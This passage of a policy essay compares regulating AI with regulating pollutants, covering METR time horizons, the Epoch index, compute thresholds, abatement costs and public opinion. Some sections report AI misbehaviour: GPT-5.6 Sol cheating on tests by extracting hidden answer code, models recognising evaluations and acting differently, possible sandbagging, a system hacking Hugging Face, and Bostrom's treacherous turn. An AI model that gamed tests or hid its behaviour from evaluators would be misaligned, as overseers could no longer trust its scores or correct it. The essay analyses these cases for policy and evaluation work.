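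Some harms may build up without ever causing a dramatic event. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanation the user likes and make other explanations harder to consider. A reviewer checking the answers one by one would approve them all, just as a moderator could approve every post in a feed that showed a teenager nothing but other people's perfect bodies.

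They give three reasons why people overlook this kind of harm. It has no single memorable event, it is hard to attribute (a lonely person may use a chatbot more because of the loneliness), and detecting it takes months of measurement instead of a quick test. They acknowledge that the evidence so far is thin. In one four-week experiment they cite, the type of chatbot researchers assigned made no significant difference to people's wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but heavy use may have been a symptom of poor wellbeing. They offer social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, but do not claim that AI will have the same effects.

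This weakens the original argument, which depends on gradual harm being visible. Lead, for example, did gradual damage for half a century while doctors who could have seen it were looking for something else.

### Which harms the threshold argument covers

Harm from fraud, spam, job loss and the slow loss of human skills mostly builds up gradually rather than arriving at a threshold. It depends largely on how many people use AI and for what, and rises roughly in step with that use. Experience so far is a reasonable guide to the next few years, as long as somebody collects the data. Harm can grow faster after a sudden improvement in capability, such as when a system becomes able to do a whole job instead of parts of it, but firms adopt the system at different times, which spreads out the effect.

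The argument does apply to harms that need a long chain of successes, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, because almost-finished attacks leave little trace in the statistics. The threshold is probably an S-shaped curve rather than a sudden jump, and tests that score each step can detect the rise. But these tests only help if people run them and are prepared to act before anyone has been hurt, which is harder to ask of politicians than responding to visible damage. The argument also applies to the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but tests of models would miss the early signs, which would appear in power grids, banks and public trust.

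The argument for a threshold best fits loss of control over a very capable system, but this case also has the least direct evidence. In 2014, Bostrom gave a reason why the harm might show no visible increase until the very end. A system whose aims conflict with ours would do better to behave well only until people can no longer switch it off. He called this the "treacherous turn". Pollution has no equivalent, since chlorine destroys ozone at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, and even step-by-step scoring might fail, because a system could deliberately do badly.

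Recent misbehaviour fits this prediction poorly, since a system waiting until it was safe to act would be unlikely to have hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when people could still shut it down. This could mean that AI systems will reveal dangerous tendencies early, as a linear pollutant causes some harm even at low doses, or that present systems are too short-sighted to wait. Developers will try to train away the visible misbehaviour, and if they succeed, it will be hard to tell from the outside whether they have removed the tendency or taught the system to hide it.

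## Can AI capability be measured as a pollutant can?

Tests that give credit for each step can show a dangerous ability developing, but a government that acts on them has to trust the scores. Environmental regulators can usually trust their measurements. An inspector puts a probe in a chimney and compares the reading with the limit in the factory's permit. Pollution and AI each have three quantities to measure, some harder than others: the input (tonnes of carbon dioxide, or computing power), the level (concentration in the air, or capability) and the harm. Sceptics of AI regulation often object that nobody can measure AI, and their objection covers all three.

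For both pollutants and AI capability, it matters whether people agree on a unit, whether independent measurements match, and whether anyone knows how those measurements relate to harm. Scientists have an excellent unit and excellent instruments for measuring carbon dioxide, but they have argued for over a century about its link to harm.

### The Mauna Loa record

Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in March 1958. His instrument shone infrared light through a sample of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of that light, so he could calculate how much of the gas was present from how much light got through. He calibrated the instrument with bottled gases of known composition and reported the results in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air.

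The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) started its own measurements on the mountain in 1974, and according to its *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* the two programmes have run in parallel ever since. Their results hardly differ, and for May 2026, UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives 432.00 ppm from Scripps and 432.3 ppm from NOAA, a gap of less than a tenth of one per cent. Spain's weather service, AEMET, has measured CO₂ on Tenerife since 1984, and its *Record atmospheric CO₂ concentration at the Izaña Observatory in 2026* (2026) shows the same seasonal cycle and rising trend.

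The series doesn't depend on any one machine either. Lava cut the road and the power line to the Mauna Loa observatory in late 2022, and NOAA staff installed solar panels and resumed work there the next year. Carbon dioxide levels are also predictable. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* predicted an average of 429.4 ± 0.6 ppm for the year.

### The long argument over climate sensitivity

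None of this precision tells anyone how much the planet will warm. For that, climate scientists need the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. As a rough approximation,

ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

where ΔT is the eventual warming in degrees Celsius, S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration in ppm, and 280 ppm is the concentration before industrialisation. In 1979 a committee chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that S was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave exactly the same range in 2013. It narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C in 2021. Clouds cause most of the trouble, because some cool the surface, others warm it, and nobody could be sure how the balance would shift.

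If the concentration stayed at 430 ppm, Charney's range would imply eventual warming of 0.9°C to 2.8°C from carbon dioxide alone, and the 2021 range would imply 1.5°C to 2.5°C. Scientists knew the concentration to one part in a thousand, but the highest estimate of its effect in Charney's range was about three times the lowest.

The price put on the damage is also disputed. The first Trump administration valued the harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $1 to $7, and in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued it at $190. Much of that gap comes from whether officials count damage outside the United States and how heavily they discount damage to future generations, and more accurate temperature measurements would not settle either question.

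It is therefore unfair to demand that AI researchers predict harm precisely before anyone regulates AI, since climate scientists never managed to do so. Climate scientists did, however, have a measured level of greenhouse gases that nobody could seriously dispute.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The AI chart that people most often compare with Keeling's comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. It plots each model's "time horizon" against its release date. Roughly, the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR constructs it in four steps:

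1. Its staff assemble tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an automatic check on each answer. The 2026 collection has 228.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.
3. The AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
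4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero, so p is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would do as follows:

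| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The same model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so a "one-hour" model is much less dependable than it sounds.

People misread the term "time horizon" in other ways too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

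Human working time is a clever unit because everybody understands an hour, but it is noisy. METR (2026) estimates that one person's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Changing the tasks can also greatly change the results for existing models, whereas a new analyser at NOAA would not change the carbon dioxide reading for 1985 by half. When METR replaced its older collection of 170 tasks with the current one in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

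In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) contrast Keeling's chart, which shows a direct measurement of a physical quantity, with METR's, which shows a statistical estimate. They re-fitted METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time humans need. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

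Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate of AI time horizons less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for such errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error of plausible size could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate does, however, depend on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. Under that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months under METR's definition over the same period.

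### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from the same test runs. The model had often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

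| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

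How to score a cheating run depends on what the score is for. A firm that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about whether a model could get round a security system might care a good deal about how well it finds faults in one. But a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem honestly, and no scoring rule can recover that information.

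METR has since changed its tests. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update includes longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Progress was still exponential on tasks with a clear right answer, a difference that a single number for "capability" would hide.

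### What a point on the Epoch index means

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does without human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. The method is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model that has taken only the hard tests can then go on the same scale as one that has taken only the easy ones.

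Adding 50 to every C and every D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models' scores.

A higher score means that a model should do better across a broad range of tests. But it makes no sense to call a model with a score of 150 "20% more capable" than one with 125, just as 25°C is not 25% hotter than 20°C. Ten points near the top of the scale also may not add as much usefulness or danger as ten points lower down. Nobody has identified a score at which a particular harm begins.

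In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% reliability. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months, close to METR's own recent trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Scripps and NOAA, because Epoch's and METR's measures both rely on tasks with answers that a computer can mark, and both will exaggerate progress if such tasks do.

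Naam estimates from company data that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The index would suggest tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a piece of software, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. The company figures are also imperfect, since employees choose which jobs to give the agents and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. Still, the gap is too large for a benchmark horizon to serve as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

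Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may have a more natural unit. The AI blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time and proposed it as a way to track the pace of progress. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Anyone with access to the model and the same text can repeat the calculation. But much of what makes recent models useful comes from later training, which need not improve their predictions of ordinary text. Smooth improvement in prediction is also a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed.

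### When the test itself is faulty

An index built on benchmarks is only as reliable as their questions. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, consists of 500 real software problems that OpenAI paid programmers to check in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or one in six of the whole set) had faulty marking that could reject a correct solution. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

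Bad marking makes a model look weaker than it is and leaked answers make it look stronger, so the score alone does not show which error is larger. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too.

Pollution instruments can also give wrong readings, as happened with ozone at the South Pole. A chemist who suspects an analyser is wrong can recalibrate it with a fresh bottle of reference gas and keep using it. But once a benchmark's answers are in a model's training data, researchers usually have to write a new test, whose scores they can't easily compare with those from the old one.

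### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a gas, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The clearest evidence comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user, in more than 180 test situations. Special training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only during tests, and the researchers couldn't determine how much.

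METR still saw the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment to a "substantial" degree. In November 2026, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. These reports describe the behavior without giving rates, and different laboratories look for different signs, so they don't establish a trend.

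Most of this work concerns how models behave. A model might also hide what it can do, and METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that capable models may moderate their performance on other evaluations too. Success on a sound test therefore shows that a model can do a dangerous task, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the test didn't bring the ability out.

Pollution regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them around. The equivalent for AI is to monitor systems while people use them for real work, which developers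 can do but outsiders mostly can't. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas evaluation awareness can appear in an AI system without anyone intending it.

### Computing power as the physical unit

Computing power is the best candidate for something in AI that regulators could count as they count tonnes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind chips perform when they train a model. Developers estimate the total with a short formula:

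C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. For each fragment, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

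Legislators have already used this unit. *AI risk thresholds*, a briefing from the European think tank CFG, cites thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the 2023 American executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in a law later that year. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to notify the authorities, test the model and report serious incidents.

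A tonne of carbon, fully burned, always produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a government can estimate a country's emissions from coal by how much it burns. Computing power is a less stable measure of AI capability, because the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of computing keeps rising. In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²³ in four years, far below the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the formula and its reported size and training text. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet its developers reported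 scores comparable with those of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models.

The link may be weakening further as AI helps with AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI assistance. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

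Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it needed to keep that evidence from competitors. By contrast, anyone can download the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide data, and a government that distrusts American scientists can set up its own station.

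Because the atmosphere is shared, measuring it also helps catch people who break pollution rules. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that levels of CFC-11, a banned gas, were falling more slowly than countries' reported production implied. Other scientists then traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to look for it in chip sales, electricity use and data-centre records.

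### Permits for computation

The most developed proposal for using computing power in this way borrows from carbon trading. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and that developers buy and sell permits to use it. He points out that cloud companies already meter their chips by the hour, and that emissions under the European carbon market have fallen by roughly 47%, even though officials issued too many permits at first and the price crashed.

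The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If independent evaluators give the first a multiplier of 0.8 for its strong safeguards, it needs permits for 3.2 × 10²⁶. If they give the second a multiplier of 1.5, it needs permits for 6 × 10²⁶. This is attractive because safety work would save developers money.

But the multiplier makes the price depend on evaluators' judgements of safeguards and misuse risk, even though Christoph favours computing power because judging a model's capabilities is subjective. Faulty tests and evaluation awareness would therefore affect the price of every permit. He does say that "compute is not harm" and that permits should be only one layer of regulation. He also acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below a threshold.

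The Montreal Protocol suggests that rough weights can still be good enough. Under the treaty, countries multiply the tonnage of each chemical by an estimate of how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. The estimate is 10 for halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, and 0.055 for HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Scientists have since revised some of these estimates, but the treaty worked because everyone used the same table. A table of weights for AI would be harder to set, since each new model would need its own weight and its developer could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result.

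### Which quantity can support a rule?

Regulators can use computing power to decide which developers must report to the government and submit to testing. Computing power has an agreed unit, developers know the figure before they start training, and only a few companies can afford the largest runs. But it can't be used to set a fixed limit on danger. A constant threshold allows more capable models every year, while one that halves every eight months soon applies to small firms and universities. Regulators could adjust the threshold to keep covering the few largest developers, which is a reasonable aim, but they would then be regulating whichever developers are most advanced instead of limiting danger to a fixed level.

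Lawmakers can't yet justify a numerical cap on AI capability. If they banned models scoring above 170 on the Epoch index, they would have to explain why models just above that score were dangerous and models just below it were not, and companies would dispute the benchmarks used to calculate the score. A rule about one specific ability is more promising. For example, the law could require tighter security before the release of any model that can take over a realistic simulated network without help. Failing that test shouldn't certify a model as safe. Because a successful takeover would trigger the security requirement, developers would have a reason not to test thoroughly, so someone else would need to run the test.

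Harm is the hardest of the three to add up, and a poor basis for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Measuring harm can still support duties to report incidents and pay compensation. Courts have long handled individual losses without a unit for adding them up, and a bank that has lost money to an AI-assisted fraud can say how much. It is harder to show that the loss would not have happened without AI, since fraud reports rarely record whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

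## Do AI's benefits make it harder to restrain than a pollutant?

A government with a good test for a dangerous ability may still fail to pass a law based on it, because somebody would have to give something up. People who expect AI to be especially hard to restrain argue that a limit on capability takes away the benefit along with the harm, because the capability is what customers want. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, is an unwanted byproduct, so drivers and householders would lose nothing if engineers could remove it from every exhaust pipe and chimney for free.

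The problem with this argument is that nobody could remove the carbon dioxide for free. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and for most of the industrial age, limiting coal meant limiting heat, steel and travel. Some restraints on AI, meanwhile, take nothing away from ordinary users. For example, a bank's customers are no worse off if an AI system refuses to help someone rob them. With both hazards, people can remove some of the harm without reducing the benefit, but they disagree about how much.

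### What governments did about DDT

The insecticide DDT brought benefits as large as those of almost any pollutant. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, teams sprayed it on the inside walls of houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and recorded cases fell from nearly 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it killed insects.

DDT is also a stock pollutant. It lasts for years in soil and builds up in animal fat, so predators at the top of the food chain take in the most. One of its breakdown products thinned the eggshells of bald eagles and other birds of prey, and their numbers collapsed. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency ended nearly all use of DDT on crops but still allowed it for public health. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, similarly restricts DDT worldwide but lets countries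 use it against disease-carrying insects, under World Health Organization guidelines, where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative.

South Africa's experience shows why the exemption mattered. The country switched from DDT to another class of insecticide in 1996, and a mosquito that could survive the new chemicals soon returned. Malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to over 60,000 in 2000. The government then resumed using DDT and introduced a better malaria drug, and cases fell steeply.

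The DDT ban took less from American farmers than it might seem. Their use of DDT had already fallen by more than 80% since 1959, partly because insects had become resistant to it, and malaria had been gone from the United States for two decades. The exemption was also fairly easy to design. A few hundred grams of DDT will cover the inside walls of a house, where little of it reaches a river, and inspectors can tell indoor spraying from crop spraying.

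The most likely counterpart to malaria control is medical research. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 57% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, a far larger share than for any other area. But an exemption for medicine would be harder to enforce than the one for DDT, because a question about how a virus infects cells may come from a vaccine designer or from someone planning an attack. A developer can restrict the relevant abilities to laboratories it has vetted, which resembles the DDT exemption, but it would then have to keep vetting them and prevent anyone from stealing the model.

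### How much people get from AI so far

ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one for every seven people. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times in the previous month.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures published by August 2026. Adoption is much higher among the largest companies. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. Yet in McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating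 profit, the same share as a year earlier.

Developers' revenue also indicates what AI is worth to its customers, but the figures for OpenAI conflict. In late September, The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) put annualised revenue close to $70 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives $50 billion for the end of November and reports that the figure had hardly changed in two months. Either one report is wrong or they measure different things. OpenAI's metric adds subscription revenue to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a busy few weeks can inflate it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts actual revenue for July to September at $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that pace.

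Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to file them with the American securities regulator before selling shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

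Revenue is an imperfect measure of benefit. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, so revenue leaves out whatever they gain. On the other hand, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so customers covered less than half its costs. Some of them might give up the service if they had to pay the full price. Anthropic's customers come much closer to covering its costs. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million. The $80.7 billion loss in the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) was mostly an accounting charge caused by the company's own rising value.

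### Users who want limits

American polls suggest that AI's billion users do not all oppose regulation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, notes that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

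Many heavy users also want limits. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, including 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved the technology. Navigator also advises campaigners on their messages, so its findings call for some caution, but Annenberg got a similar result. In its survey, 65% said the government had done too little, including 43% of those who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

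The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Drivers can feel the same way about cars, and many Americans who bought petrol every week also wanted cleaner air. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to help set assignments and wants the government to protect children from it.

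CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to end it, since most expected medical breakthroughs and thought the country had to keep ahead of China. In a May poll by Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% of voters thought regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation.

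None of these findings shows whether people would still support limits on AI if they had to give something up. In polls about climate policy, Americans' willingness to pay a monthly charge drops steeply as the charge rises, and support for limits on AI might drop similarly if the limits meant giving up a better model. AI is still a secondary issue for most voters. In Navigator's October survey, 21% put it among their top five priorities, three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

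### The cost of preventing a little more harm

Economists have a way of describing how the price of restraint changes. The marginal abatement cost is the cost of removing one more unit of harm. If C(A) is the total cost of removing A units, the marginal cost is the slope of that curve:

MAC = dC/dA

The cost of removing each further unit of pollution usually rises, because people take the cheapest steps first. A factory can fix its leaks for very little, then fit a filter, and after that it may have to close a production line. The standard advice is to keep cutting pollution until removing the next unit would cost as much as the damage it would do.

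Here is a made-up example for an AI developer trying to reduce fraud. The costs include lost business and whatever honest users give up.

| Step | Yearly cost | Frauds prevented | Cost per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close accounts already linked to fraud | $1 million | 10,000 | $100 |
| Have a second model check suspicious requests | $10 million | 20,000 | $500 |
| Demand proof of identity from every user | $100 million | 10,000 | $10,000 |
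| Withdraw the system | $5 billion | 10,000 | $500,000 |

If the average fraud costs its victim $2,000, the developer should take the first two steps and tolerate the remaining 20,000 frauds.

The upper rows of the table list safety measures, which leave most of the service intact, much as a catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust without limiting how far the owner drives. Testing a model before release and protecting it from theft are also safety measures. Withdrawing the system gives up the service, like leaving the car at home. A cap or pause on training gives up future capability instead of present use. Some measures fall in between, such as filters that also refuse the vaccine designer's questions.

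Catastrophic risk can overturn the ranking in the table. Suppose that only withdrawal would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that killed everybody. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies the figure of about $10 million per life that the US government uses when it sets safety rules. At that value, removing the risk would be worth $10,000 to each person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans, far more than the $5 billion cost of withdrawal. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $3.4 billion and withdrawal would not be worth it. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to choose between those two probabilities, and the $10 million value comes from small everyday risks, so it may not apply to the death of everyone at once.

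### Is AI safety cheap?

Newman claimed that the dollar cost of AI safety is trivial compared with the cost of rebuilding the energy system. McKinsey estimated in 2022 that reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would take about $9.2 trillion a year in spending on energy and land use, $3.5 trillion more than the world was then spending. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds that most energy spending replaces what people would have spent on fuel and older equipment, so the $3.5 trillion increase is the fairer figure.

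OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If they spent a fifth of their revenue on safety for a year at that rate, they would spend about $22 billion, less than 1% of the extra spending on energy. Including several other developers would raise the total but wouldn't change the conclusion that Newman is right about safety measures by a wide margin.

It is less clear whether such measures would be enough. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping control of untrustworthy AI systems, as saying that researchers now know of about 40 things developers could do, "none of which seem that hard", that would probably remove most of the problem. Dahlgren infers that political will is scarcer than technical solutions. But according to the same essay, Shlegeris also thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely, so he presumably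 doubts that developers will do all 40. Even an inexpensive precaution can delay a company by weeks, which it thinks a rival will use to overtake it.

Whether Newman's claim holds for limits on capability depends on the forgone benefits, which he leaves out. The world economy produces somewhat over $110 trillion a year. A limit that delayed a technology by one year would cost more than $1 trillion if the technology would have raised output by 1%, and more than that year's extra energy spending if it would have raised output by 5%. These sums are forecasts, and the McKinsey survey of company profits gives little support to the larger one so far. But people who expect enormous benefits from AI can't also call a long pause cheap. To defend one, they would have to argue that it is worth the money, which Jones's figures allow.

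Limiting AI capability may also become more expensive over time, whereas cutting emissions became cheaper as solar panels improved. If each new AI system does more valuable work than the last, holding back the next one would mean giving up more.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A restraint can benefit society overall and still fail politically. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each and save 300 million people $10 each. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying against the law, but hardly anyone will give up an evening to campaign for it, especially since they will get the $10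 anyway if it passes.

| Hazard | Concentrated gains | Spread-out gains | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Makers of the lead additive | Drivers | Children, especially in cities |
| Coal and oil | Producers and the towns around them | Almost everyone who uses energy | Everyone, later generations most |
| AI | Developers, chip makers, investors | Over a billion users | Fraud victims, displaced workers and, at worst, everyone |

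Large groups do sometimes win. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act by the end of the year, over the car industry's objections. People could see and smell the smog, and that may have mattered more than how much each of them stood to gain.

Olson's theory also helps explain where resistance to AI has been most effective. A data centre concentrates noise, construction and demand for electricity in one district, so its neighbours have a strong reason to organise. Resources cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. In the October poll, 72% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their own community. But the neighbours want the data centre built elsewhere, and moving it to another state doesn't make the models trained there less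 capable.

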